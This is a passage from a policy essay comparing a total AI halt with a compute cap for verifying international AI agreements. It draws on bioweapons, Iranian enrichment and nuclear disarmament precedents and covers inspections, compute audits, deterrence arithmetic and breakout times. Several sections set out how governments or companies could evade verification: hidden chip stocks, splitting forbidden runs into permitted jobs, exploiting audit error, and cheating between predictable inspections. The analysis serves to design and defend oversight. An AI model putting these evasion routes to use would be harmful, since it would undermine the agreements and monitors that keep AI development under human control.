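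The biggest difference from the proposed AI agreements is that the convention had no inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Inspections might also have weakened the Soviet motive to cheat. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said he had believed the United States was cheating too, until he visited its former weapons sites in December 1991.

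### Whether insiders would report a secret project

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a discouraging precedent for supporters of a halt, who hope that someone inside a large secret project would report it. If the programme employed an average of 20,000 people in the fifteen years before Pasechnik defected, it had one defector who could describe it in detail for about 300,000 person-years of work. At that rate, a secret AI project with 500 staff would last 600 years on average before anyone exposed it.

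The true rate for an AI project would probably be higher in most countries. The Soviet Union watched its scientists closely and rarely let them travel, and many people in the programme knew only their own part of it. AI researchers often move between companies and countries, and more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies have publicly asked for the means to slow development. But a government planning to cheat would choose its staff carefully, and one with powerful security services could copy many of the Soviet precautions.

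A shutdown would make a violation easier for insiders to recognise. An electrician who saw racks of AI chips running would know they were illegal. Under a training-only halt, the electrician might assume the chips were answering users' requests, though the engineers running the job would know it was training. Under a cap, even an engineer might not know whether the run was over the limit, since managers could divide it among several teams and tell each that its share was legal. A state could keep its staff from talking under any of these rules, but it might not need to under a cap.

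### Cutting off the supply

Krueger's best reply to the displacement objection is that if countries dismantled the chip industry, a violator who needed more chips would have to rebuild it first. AI chips come from a few enormous factories, and he thinks having to rebuild would probably give other countries years to negotiate. This argument doesn't depend on informants. A ban on biological weapons can't create the same delay, because a country can grow new bacteria from a small sample.

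A cap would leave those factories open. Even if a register and inspectors cut the smuggled share of the world's AI chips from about 3 percent to 0.3 percent, about 60,000 smuggled chips would remain, and smugglers could add more every year. A training-only halt would have much the same weakness.

A hidden stock of chips would last for years even under a shutdown. If a government hid 100,000 chips before the agreement began and a fifth of them failed each year, it would still have about 33,000 after five years. With no new chips to steal, it could train less each year, but it could still finish many runs of 10^24 FLOP in those five years.

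A cap also leaves governments with a motive to hide, because they would have to train any model above the limit in secret. But under a high cap, a government could legally get a fairly powerful model and might decide that a secret one wasn't worth the risk. The objection that a halt would push more training into secret therefore holds for governments during the first years of a shutdown, and for longer under a training-only halt. It also holds for small groups that already own enough chips, although their runs would be far smaller. It is weakest for companies that depend on selling their models, because they could disguise an illegal model as a legal one more easily under a cap.

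## Does a legal AI industry help inspectors or give cheaters cover?

Critics of a total halt also object that it would close the companies inspectors could learn most from. A company that trains models legally keeps records, answers to regulators and employs people whom inspectors can interview. Supporters of a halt can reply that such a company also owns everything a violator needs and has a legitimate reason to own it.

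### What each side gains

Olli Heinonen (2014), who had worked on nuclear inspections in several countries, told the US Senate that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) draws its strength from access to material, facilities, equipment and people. A legal AI industry could give inspectors similar access to chips, data centres, records and staff. Governments also have some influence over companies that work in the open, but they could not ask a secret laboratory to accept audits. In December 2026, the White House announced that leading AI companies would hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

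Legal employers also make it easier to keep track of people. Suppose 20,000 people know how to train advanced models, and 90 percent of them work for declared companies. Inspectors looking for a secret project could concentrate on the other 2,000. After a shutdown, all 20,000 would have moved to other work, and inspectors might not notice that 200 of them had joined the same army research unit. But a legal industry trains new people every year, while the skills would slowly become rarer after a shutdown.

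Inspectors at working data centres can also learn what normal activity looks like. The forum essay *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that a verification system must be tested to identify its typical false positives and their causes. Inspectors could then recognise lawful jobs that tend to trigger false alarms. But this knowledge mostly solves a problem that legal work creates, since inspectors don't need to recognise ordinary computing at a site that is meant to be off. It would be more useful for finding hidden sites. For example, if inspectors know how many spare parts 100,000 declared chips normally need, they can spot an order for twice as many.

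A legal industry could help cheaters. In *Next Steps to Achieve a Comprehensive Deal* (Albright, 2014), the nuclear analyst David Albright argued that Iran would probably prefer to build up its declared nuclear plants, factories and research, because it could claim they were all civilian. If Iran later decided to make a bomb, it could misuse those plants or use its factories and expertise to equip secret ones. Similarly, a government under a graduated cap could order more chips than it needed, train a large staff and build clusters with fast links without breaking any rule.

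Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* criticizes a proposed US-China deal that would pause AI software progress while both countries built up huge amounts of computing power. It argues that if the deal collapsed, the new chips would greatly speed up the runaway AI development the deal was meant to prevent.

Legal work can also disguise illegal work directly, for instance when a developer splits a forbidden training run into several permitted jobs. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist) proposes a way for cloud providers to detect this. The method would help catch a customer who was deceiving the provider, but it wouldn't help if the provider took part in the scheme.

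### Logging every job

The most detailed plan for auditing a legal AI industry comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. In November 2026, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power. The plan has four steps:

1. The company logs every job its chips perform. Each entry gives the type and number of chips, the time and the user, and entries for research jobs also include the code and data.
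2. The company converts the entries to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sorts them by purpose. It also estimates how much of its capacity was idle.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it says don't make its models more capable.
4. An independent auditor checks the disclosure.

In one example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute to make its models more capable and 19 percent to serve customers. The company could promise to reduce the first share, and outsiders could check that it had.

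Lifland, who works on the same project, thinks nearly every slowdown short of a shutdown needs such disclosures, because a company can get around almost any restriction by doing the forbidden work on chips nobody effectively monitors. Auditors therefore have to confirm that the known chips are doing what the company says and that there are no hidden ones. This applies to a training-only halt as much as to a cap. It applies less to a very high cap, such as 10^27 FLOP, because a company with fewer than about 63,000 H100-equivalents couldn't reach that within a year even if it used all of them.

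The logs would give auditors a good chance of catching some kinds of cheating. Suppose a company with a million H100-equivalents says it devotes 11 percent of them, or 110,000, to research that doesn't improve its models' capabilities, but 10,000 of those chips are secretly improving its models. If auditors pick 30 of these projects at random, in proportion to the compute they use, they have a 94 percent chance of picking at least one that the company has misdescribed. They would still have to recognize that the description was false, but they could draw another sample two weeks later. They couldn't use this method to catch a hidden site with 10,000 chips, because they would have no list of its projects to sample.

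A company could also leave jobs out of the log, or explain gaps in it with innocent reasons that would not be available under a shutdown. In Dean and Larsen's example, 7 percent of the chips are idle, which would be 70,000 in a fleet of a million. Some would be spares and others new machines not yet in use, but an auditor would have to check that none was secretly being used to train a model. The log also omits the text of conversations with customers whose data the company has agreed not to keep.

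### What a 6 percent error amounts to

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even under that pressure. This figure is an estimate rather than a test result, and in a blog post of the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they are not very confident in any particular detail of the proposal.

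If the 6 percent applies to a company's whole fleet, it can be a lot of chips. The next table compares it with a hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents, the estimated detection limit. The comparison assumes the chips run at half speed.

| Company's fleet (H100-equivalents) | 6 percent of the fleet | Equivalent number of 10,000-chip sites | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
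| 100,000 | 6,000 | 0.6 | 3.9 days | 11 years |
| 167,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 2.3 days | 6.3 years |
| 1,000,000 | 60,000 | 6 | 9 hours | 13 months |
| 3,000,000 | 180,000 | 18 | 3 hours | 4 months |

The last row is realistic. Epoch AI's figures imply that the five largest owners of AI chips had an average of almost 3 million H100-equivalents each at the end of 2025, although they rent out many of these chips. The error in auditing one such owner could therefore be larger than any hidden site that Koopmanschap and Barten consider possible.

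A violator probably couldn't exploit all of the error in an audit. Some of it would come from honest mistakes, such as a poor conversion between types of chip, and the rest might be scattered among thousands of jobs. Auditors would also know where the chips were and could return without warning. Even so, audit error adds to the risk of hidden sites, because a government under a cap could use both, whereas under a shutdown it could use only hidden sites.

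How much the error matters depends on the rule. Larsen and Dean suggest capping capabilities research at 15 percent of a company's compute. For a company with a million chips, the cap would be 150,000 chips, and an undetected 6 percent (60,000 chips) would raise the total to 210,000. The slowdown would be weaker than promised, but the company would still use far fewer chips for this research than the 640,000 in the example without a cap. Under a training-only halt, the same 60,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP overnight.

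### The secrets in the records

Better audits would reduce the error, but they would also reveal more about the work to outsiders. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state might secretly build weapons and another monitors it. The monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state learns how to attack or outbuild the other. If deterring cheating requires more monitoring than the inspected state can safely allow, no agreement will work.

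The monitoring needed rises steeply as cheating gets faster. As an invented example, suppose a deal gives a state benefits worth 20 if it complies. A successful violation is worth 100 more to the state than being punished, and each attempt reduces its payoff by 2. The state loses the benefits if inspectors detect an attempt, or if an attempt succeeds and everyone finds out. If an attempt has a 10 percent chance of succeeding before the next inspection, inspectors need about a 33 percent chance of detecting one that hasn't yet succeeded. If the chance of success is 20 percent, they need about an 88 percent chance. This calculation ignores the lower value of future benefits. Coe and Vaynman also think a ban on nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of 100 weapons, because secretly building a few would change the balance of power more under a ban.

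Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, it did so because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the 2003 war. A country that keeps inspectors away from a data centre might likewise be hiding something other than a forbidden training run.

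Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worse where the restricted activity resembles lawful work or takes place near other secrets. An idle data centre largely avoids both problems, since inspecting it reveals little beyond the number of chips, which the country would have to declare anyway. A running data centre has both problems, and the logs that Dean and Larsen propose would contain the code and data behind a company's research, which would be valuable to a rival. Military clusters would be worse, because their workloads might reveal what an army is planning.

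The AI Futures Project's plan reduces this risk by letting an auditor examine the full logs, while the public sees mainly totals and descriptions of about 30 projects. That might satisfy the American public, but the Chinese government would have little reason to trust an auditor hired by an American company. If Chinese inspectors checked the logs themselves, the risk would return. Daley adds that better AI will let inspectors infer more from the same records, so data that looks harmless when two countries sign an agreement may later reveal secrets. Secure systems and cryptographic proofs might help, but they are still in development.

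A shutdown has less of an advantage away from declared sites. Coe and Vaynman point out that a ban on producing material for nuclear bombs mostly requires inspections of a few large plants, but a ban on building the bombs could require inspections of many military bases. Lowering the limit on training also gives inspectors more places to search. To enforce a cap of 10^27 FLOP, they mainly need to look for sites with tens of thousands of chips. To enforce a limit of 10^24, they might have to look inside any army building that could hold several dozen. A shutdown would therefore protect secrets in data centres but might expose more secrets on military bases.

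### Iran's centrifuges

Governments have argued for more than twenty years about whether inspectors in Iran would do better with a small legal uranium enrichment industry or none at all. Enrichment uses centrifuges to increase the proportion of uranium atoms that split easily. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, and weapons need about 90 percent, but the same centrifuges can produce both. Inspectors face the same difficulty with chips that can both train AI models and run them.

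The United States at first demanded that Iran enrich no uranium. According to the Arms Control Association's *Zero Enrichment* (2025), this demand appears to have contributed to the American rejection of a 2005 Iranian offer to stop at 164 centrifuges. By 2012, Washington had accepted that Iran could keep some enrichment, and in 2015 the two countries and five other powers reached a deal. It limited Iran to 5,060 of its oldest type of centrifuge. According to JINSA, an American think tank, the framework for the deal confined enrichment to one site, Natanz, and to 3.67 percent for 15 years. The Center for American Progress (2015) expected that confining enrichment to one site would make verification easier.

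The deal let inspectors monitor the manufacture of centrifuge parts as well as Natanz, because Iran could have put uncounted machines in a secret plant. This is the nuclear equivalent of tracking AI chips from the factory. Iran stopped applying the deal's monitoring measures on 23 February 2021, almost three years after the United States had left the deal, and removed the IAEA's cameras and other equipment in June 2022. The IAEA (2025) says it lost track of how many centrifuges and key parts Iran had made and will not be able to recover this knowledge. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker had already warned in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021) that inspectors were becoming less able to detect equipment going to undeclared sites.

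The Arms Control Association thinks a small enrichment programme with strict inspections is enough. In June 2025, it estimated that Iran could make enough material for one bomb within days, and that the right limits could extend this to three or four months. It gave even more weight to monitoring, including instruments that continuously report the enrichment level and daily access to enrichment plants. The Stimson Center, another think tank, agrees that verifiable limits are enough, but concedes that no enrichment would be best for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Both note that Iran has consistently refused to give up enrichment, so insisting on zero might produce no agreement.

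Supporters of a total halt can point out that limits invite disputes about whether a breach was deliberate. In February 2023, inspectors found that Iran had enriched some uranium to 84 percent, far above the 60 percent it had declared. According to the Jerusalem Post, Iran dismissed this as an accident and later expelled several of the inspectors who had found it. Under a total ban, any newly enriched uranium would have been a violation, whether or not Iran had meant to reach 84 percent.

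This example is weaker than it looks, because Iran had openly abandoned the 3.67 percent limit by then. The inspectors also made the discovery at a plant they were allowed to visit, and they would have found nothing at a secret one.

Heinonen gave a better example of accidental breaches. Under a temporary deal that began in 2014, Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew because of practical difficulties, even though the deal was otherwise going fairly well. A working plant keeps adding to the stock, so Iran would have had to act almost every month to stay below a cap. He thought limiting the number of centrifuges was much sounder. For AI, this suggests that a limit on chips would cause fewer disputes than a limit on total FLOP, because the total also keeps rising while the machines run.

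Despite his worry about cover, Albright also accepted a limit above zero. He wanted it low enough to give the outside world time to react, and estimated that Iran would need a year to make enough material for a bomb with about 2,000 centrifuges, compared with about two months with the number it had installed. He also wanted tight restrictions on centrifuge factories and research. A cap on AI training based on the same principle would limit both how many chips a country could have and what it could do with them.

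### Could a halt require the same access?

Iran's experience suggests that inspectors' access depends much more on what an agreement requires than on whether the industry is legal. Iran's legal uranium enrichment industry kept operating after February 2021, and even expanded, but inspectors lost access to the centrifuge workshops.

Verifying a limit of zero also requires access. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. In February 2026, the Associated Press reported that the agency couldn't verify whether Iran had stopped all enrichment. In November, Murphy reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) that inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites. Inspectors have also never visited an enrichment plant in Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025. Iran cites security concerns as one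 reason for limiting cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026), and Coe and Vaynman describe this type of fear. If Iran has stopped enriching, it can't prove that while it keeps inspectors out.

A halt could require the access that Iran granted in 2015. After South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, Heinonen recalls, the IAEA monitored the country from 1993 to 2010 before concluding that all its nuclear material was in peaceful use. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors stayed at a factory gate long after the banned missiles were gone. An AI agreement could also let inspectors enter former laboratories, examine old sales records and interview people who used to train models. But South Africa kept a civilian nuclear industry, so its case doesn't show how well inspections would work after an entire industry had closed.

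The legal industry would still be hard to replace as a source of information about the past. Heinonen's first requirement for a deal with Iran was a complete declaration of its past and current nuclear work, because inspectors need a baseline for checking everything else. If a shutdown closed AI companies before anyone had collected their records, inspectors might never learn how many chips each company had owned or where its spare machines went. The IAEA lost count of Iran's centrifuges, and that case shows that later access may not fill such a gap.

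Governments could avoid this by requiring companies to hand over their records and let inspectors count their chips before switching anything off. They could also require compute disclosures before the halt, so that inspectors started with months of audited logs. The delay would be risky, because a government that knew a halt was coming could use those months to move chips to a hidden site.

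## Does a halt raise the reward for cheating?

An agreement can hold even if inspectors miss some violations, as long as they catch enough to deter cheating. The more a cheater could gain, the more often inspectors must catch cheaters. Critics of a halt think a cheater would gain more under a halt than under a cap, because everyone else would have stopped training and nobody would be catching up.

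### When is cheating a bad bet?

The simplest model of deterrence needs three numbers. A government that cheats gains G if nobody finds out and loses L if inspectors catch it, which they do with probability p. On average it can expect (1 − p)G − pL. Cheating is a losing bet when this is below zero, which means that

p > G / (G + L).

If the penalty L is 4, the required chance of detection is 20 percent for a prize G of 1, 50 percent for a prize of 4, and 80 percent for a prize of 16. The required chance depends only on the ratio of G to L. If a halt made the prize four times as large, governments could in principle keep the required chance the same by making the penalty four times as heavy.

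An agreement can deter cheating even if most cheating would go undetected. If the prize is 1, a detection rate just above 20 percent is enough to deter. A government that cheated anyway, perhaps because it misjudged the odds, would escape detection almost 80 percent of the time.

The formula also assumes that the penalty arrives before the cheater gets what it wanted. If other countries do not always respond in time to a detected violation, and the cheater keeps the whole prize when they don't, the required detection rate is the original rate divided by the chance of a timely response.

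| Gain from cheating (loss if caught is 4) | Detection needed if the response always comes in time | If it comes in time three times out of four | If it comes in time half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 27% | 40% |
| 4 | 50% | 67% | 100% |
| 16 | 80% | Impossible | Impossible |

If the reward for cheating is large enough, even perfect inspections can't deter it when governments are slow to act on the findings. Delay is likely because a state that is caught can offer excuses. Perkovich and Acton point out in *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that a state caught early in a secret bomb programme could say it had never meant to finish a weapon, or had only wanted to warn an adversary. Similarly, a government caught with 5,000 undeclared AI chips could say that an official had forgotten to register them.

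On the other hand, a long project gives inspectors repeated chances to find it. If they have a 5 percent chance of finding a secret site each month, they have a 46 percent chance over a year and 71 percent over two. Repeated inspections help against large training runs but not small ones. A hidden site with 10,000 chips running at half speed needs a little over two days to perform 10^24 FLOP, and inspectors would have only about a 0.4 percent chance of finding it in that time.

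Repeated inspections also let the cheater watch the inspectors. Game theorists have studied this problem since early work on arms-reduction treaties, according to *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013). *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) generalises a version in which the inspector has fewer visits than periods to cover and the other side can count the visits. Suppose inspectors may visit a data centre once a year, in a quarter they choose at random. A violator can wait for the visit and then cheat safely until the end of the year. This works whenever the visit comes before the last quarter, which is three years out of four on average. Inspectors can avoid this by keeping the right to come back.

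The formula also leaves out fear of the technology. If a government values a lead at 16 but thinks a secret project has a 10 percent chance of ending in a catastrophe that would cost it 100, its expected gain is only 4.4, and the detection rate needed to deter it drops from 80 percent to 52. If it put the chance of catastrophe at 15 percent, it wouldn't want to cheat even with no chance of being caught. A government that signed a halt because it feared AI would presumably think somewhat like this, although it might also believe that its own scientists were more careful than everyone else's.

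### Being ahead and being dangerous

Whether a halt raises the reward for cheating depends on what the cheater wants. A government may want a relative lead over its rivals, or it may want a model with a particular dangerous ability, such as automating AI research, in which case absolute capability matters.

The next table gives both in months of unrestricted progress. It uses invented numbers, which put today's best models at zero and dangerous capability 24 months away, and assume that a cap would let everyone advance by 12 months before stopping.

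| Months of progress | Halt | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| Level that rivals reach lawfully | 0 | 12 |
| Cheater's level after six months of secret work | 6 | 18 |
| Cheater's lead | 6 | 6 |
| Distance left to dangerous capability | 18 | 6 |

The cheater's lead is the same in both columns, but it would probably last longer under a halt. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a compute cap doesn't stop progress, because developers can still improve their data and algorithms. Rivals under a cap would therefore gradually catch up with a government that had cheated once. Under a halt that also restricted research, as the MIRI draft would, they would stay where they were until somebody discovered the violation. This difference is limited, because a government that kept cheating could stay ahead under either rule, and rivals that had reached the cap could no longer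 catch up by using more compute.

If a shutdown turned off every other large cluster, a country could get ahead without training anything. It could run an existing model on 10,000 hidden chips and be the only country with AI on that scale. Under a training-only halt, the same chips would give it little advantage, since everyone would have lawful access to similar models. The risk under a shutdown is the strongest form of the critics' case, because the cheating country would gain its advantage on the first day, before inspectors had any chance to find the site.

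For dangerous capability, the comparison is reversed. In the example, a cheater needs 24 months of secret progress starting from a halt and 12 starting from the cap. With a 5 percent chance of detection each month, inspectors would catch the cheater 71 percent of the time under the halt and 46 percent under the cap. If L is 4, a government would be deterred from pursuing a prize of up to 9.7 under the halt, but only 3.4 under the cap. The halt could therefore make the prize almost three times as valuable and still deter cheating equally well.

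A cap might shorten the warning time even more than this suggests, because progress may speed up as AI helps with research. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) assumes that an unrestricted developer takes 18 months to get from a model that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half about 3. If a cap let everyone reach the halfway point, a developer that then broke it would therefore need about 3 months to finish instead of 18.

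All of this assumes that the cap is well above the level at which a halt would freeze AI. If governments set the cap near the compute used to train the best existing models, a cheater would be about as far from a dangerous model under either rule. If someone had already trained a dangerous model before a halt began, that distance would be zero.

### How long a breakout would take

A government can also cheat openly, by announcing that it is leaving the agreement and using whatever it has. Inspectors would notice at once, and how long other countries would then have to respond depends mostly on what happened to the chips under the agreement.

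| State of the chips | What a violator must do before training | Likely preparation time |
|---|---|---|
| Dismantled, with the factories closed | Rebuild the chip industry, make new chips and build data centres | Years |
| Idle in their data centres | Restore the power and bring back the staff | Days or weeks |
| Running under a cap | Assign more chips, or the same chips for longer | Almost none |

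The training itself takes the same time in every row. For instance, a run of 10^27 FLOP on a million H100-equivalents at half speed takes 23 days.

Krueger's case for dismantling the chip industry relies on the first row, where other countries would have years to negotiate. If the chips are still running, he warns in *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it*, other countries might have months while the violator trains a new model. They might have only days if fine-tuning an existing model could make it threatening, or seconds if the violator just has to use it in a forbidden way.

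Idling chips would delay a violator much less than dismantling them. Once the power was back, 100,000 idle chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in under six hours. States could lengthen the delay by storing the chips away from the data centres and tearing down the buildings. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned build at gigawatt scale would take 12. Those steps would therefore add perhaps four months to a year, unless the violator had prepared a building in advance.

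The MIRI draft leaves chips in place, although Scher and colleagues admit that this may make breakout time too short. They accept this risk for two reasons. They want people to keep the benefits of existing models, which also makes the agreement more politically acceptable, and they are optimistic that good verification and willingness to enforce the rules would stop "rogue states" from building superintelligence. The second reason is weaker for the United States and China, which would own most of the chips and be the hardest countries to punish.

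Dismantling chips gives the best protection against an open breakout but the worst against a hidden stock, because it slows down the response as well as the violation. Krueger's argument leaves out this drawback. Suppose a government secretly kept 100,000 chips through a shutdown. Its rivals might learn of this within a few months and still need years before they could train anything comparable, so they would have to rely on sanctions, sabotage or force. If they had left their own chips idle instead of dismantling them, they could switch them on within weeks, and the cheater's lead would be worth less.

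Breakout time can also shrink while everyone obeys the rules. Gan considers a pause in which two countries stop improving their models but keep adding chips, as in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a pause from 2035 to 2040. One country starts six months behind and would at first need 12 months of secret work to reach the other's frozen models, because it used to make most of its progress by learning from the leader, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. After two years of compliance, it would have enough additional chips to catch up in 5.74 months.

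In Gan's main example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes more expensive than the agreement is worth after 18.9 months, less than a third of the planned five years. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to 31.8 months, and doubling it would make the agreement unworkable from the start. If the weaker country had as many chips as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. These figures depend on assumed payoffs, so the dates mean little. The mechanism is more convincing, and it applies to a training-only halt and to any cap that lets countries accumulate chips, though closing the chip factories would stop it.

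### A few hidden warheads

Nuclear strategists have long argued about whether cheating brings a greater advantage when the limit is zero. In 1961 Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, argued that as countries approached complete disarmament, ever smaller numbers of hidden weapons would matter, so inspections would have to become more thorough. Ten secret warheads would add 0.2 percent to an arsenal of 5,000 and 10 percent to an arsenal of 100, and would give their owner a monopoly if nobody else had any.

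Perkovich and Acton show that verification did not have to catch every violation while arsenals were large. The INF Treaty banned the SS-20 missile outright, but American officials considered a violation militarily significant only at about 50 missiles, and planned their inspections accordingly. Fifty missiles could have carried 150 warheads. The United States could tolerate that uncertainty because it had so many other nuclear weapons.

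The same uncertainty would be alarming in a world without nuclear weapons. When the United States checked its stocks of plutonium and highly enriched uranium in the 1990s, its records and measurements differed by enough material for around a thousand warheads. A former Chinese nuclear official told one of the two authors that the uncertainties in the American and Russian inventories were greater than all the material China had ever produced.

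The economist Thomas Schelling preferred the existing nuclear quiet to abolishing nuclear weapons, which he thought might make the world more dangerous. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) argued that we should ask how many weapons a country could produce, and how soon, rather than whether it "has the bomb". Former nuclear powers would still have the expertise, and any of them could hide enough plutonium for a bomb in a kitchen freezer. He expected each to keep "hair-trigger mobilization plans" and a list of its rivals' nuclear facilities to attack. In a crisis they would race to rearm, and whoever got the first few weapons could threaten the others or destroy their facilities.

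Perkovich and Acton give three reasons why the problem might be less severe than Wiesner's argument implies. Governments may disagree about whether a few warheads would be an unacceptable threat. They may also come to trust one another as years of inspections find no violations, so that the most demanding checks come at around 100 warheads rather than at the end. Stronger enforcement can also partly make up for weaker verification.

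Lawrence Freedman, one of the critics invited to respond, thought the dangerous period would come just before abolition, when a small numerical advantage starts to matter. He worried less about the period afterwards, because rebuilding an arsenal would take a long time and a country caught trying would face severe penalties. But he assumed that no country had kept some warheads back.

The journalist Jonathan Schell had proposed that countries keep the ability to rebuild their weapons within weeks, so that a cheater's monopoly would be brief. Idle AI chips would serve the same purpose. The defence expert Michael Quinlan objected that a government might begin rearming during a crisis to show resolve and provoke its opponent into doing the same. Harald Müller, another invited critic, expected both sides to race to prepare, each fearing that the other was a step closer to usable weapons. Both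 objections would apply to two governments that each had a million AI chips ready to switch on.

The closest nuclear equivalent to a compute cap is a suggestion by Achilles Zaluar that Perkovich and Acton single out in *What's Next?*. Zaluar proposed going from thousands of weapons to a few hundred as an intermediate step toward abolition. He thought this would bring many of the benefits of abolition without its supposed dangers, since a few hidden warheads would change little.

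### Where the comparison fails

Schelling's schedule applies to AI almost unchanged. A country that had dismantled its clusters would still have its engineers, its published research and probably copies of its models. Rivals would want to know how quickly it could start again, and they could not learn that from an agreement that covered only how many chips were currently running.

But hidden chips are less useful than hidden warheads. A government can make threats with a warhead as soon as it can deliver one. With a hidden cluster, it must first train a model, which takes days, months or years, and then find a way to turn the model into military or economic power. This gives inspectors more time to find the site, unless the government only wants to run a model it already has. The government also knows roughly what a warhead will do, but it can't be sure in advance what a larger model will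 be capable of or whether the model can be controlled.

Under a training-only halt, every country would keep using its existing models, so a secretly trained one would add to what its owner already had rather than create a monopoly. In that respect, this kind of halt resembles Zaluar's few hundred warheads more than abolition, so Schelling's warning applies mainly to a shutdown.

The two cases also differ in how other countries could punish a cheater. If every country had given up nuclear weapons, nobody could retaliate against a nuclear cheater with nuclear weapons. Countries that halted AI would keep their armies and nuclear weapons, so a cheater would have more to lose, at least until its AI could overcome those defences. Threatening to use these forces would be risky, and Krueger warns that enforcement could quickly escalate to war.

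The nuclear comparison may also understate the reward for cheating. Daley notes that some nuclear agreements worked partly because the two superpowers were roughly equal and each could destroy the other. A large enough lead in AI might be lasting and decisive. If so, cheating would be extremely tempting under a cap as well as a halt, particularly for a government that could gain such a lead quickly. A country already in the lead would also have little reason to accept monitoring under either rule.

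## Which rule stays verifiable as training needs less compute?

A limit in FLOP restrains AI only as long as a given amount of computation produces roughly the same capability. That doesn't last long, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. This algorithmic progress makes both a cap and a halt harder to verify every year.

### How fast the requirement falls

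In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that matching AlexNet, a 2012 model that sorts photographs into categories, took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012. Hardware improvements multiply this gain.

Language models have improved faster. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. Anson Ho, who led the work behind that estimate, and his colleagues later put the gain at about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. Their figure may be somewhat too high if developers have tuned newer models to do well on benchmarks.

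After three years, a training run that once took 10^27 FLOP would take 1/27 as much compute at the lower rate and 1/216 as much at the higher one. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed 7.2-fold.

Both rates may already be out of date. In November, AP (2026) reported that METR, an independent monitoring group, had found Anthropic developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before reinforcement learning. Larger training runs can also lower it, so the faster fall isn't a direct measure of better algorithms.

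### What Anthropic's figures mean for existing limits

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one run.

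A cap of 10^26 FLOPs would therefore have allowed most of Anthropic's 2026 models, and a cap of 10^27 would have left room for runs at least ten times as large. California and New York already use 10^26 to decide which models face extra safety duties. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering that threshold to 10^25, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, near the estimated detection limit, could perform 10^26 FLOP in about nine and a half months. In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute.

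One reply in the thread, by Vladimir Nesov, was less pessimistic. Nesov argued that a claim about "most" models still allows the strongest ones to have used more compute, and that the important question is how much compute dangerous capabilities need. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 might have taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods could match it with 10^26.

A secret project would also need Anthropic's methods or equally good ones. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since developers need it for experiments as well as the final run. A secret project that had to discover the methods itself would be much slower than one that stole them.

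### When a hidden site catches up with a cap

Suppose governments set a cap of 10^27 FLOP because they think a larger run would produce a particular dangerous capability. A hidden site with 10,000 chips can perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, roughly an eighth of the cap. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, it will have fallen eightfold after

t = log 8 / log r years.

That is 1.9 years at threefold and 1.2 years at sixfold. From then on, the site could train the dangerous model within a year.

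The next table follows the same dangerous capability over five years, with chips running at 40 percent of full speed.

| Years since the cap took effect | Size of the dangerous run, falling threefold a year | Smallest hidden site that could finish it in a year | Size of the dangerous run, falling sixfold a year | Smallest hidden site that could finish it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
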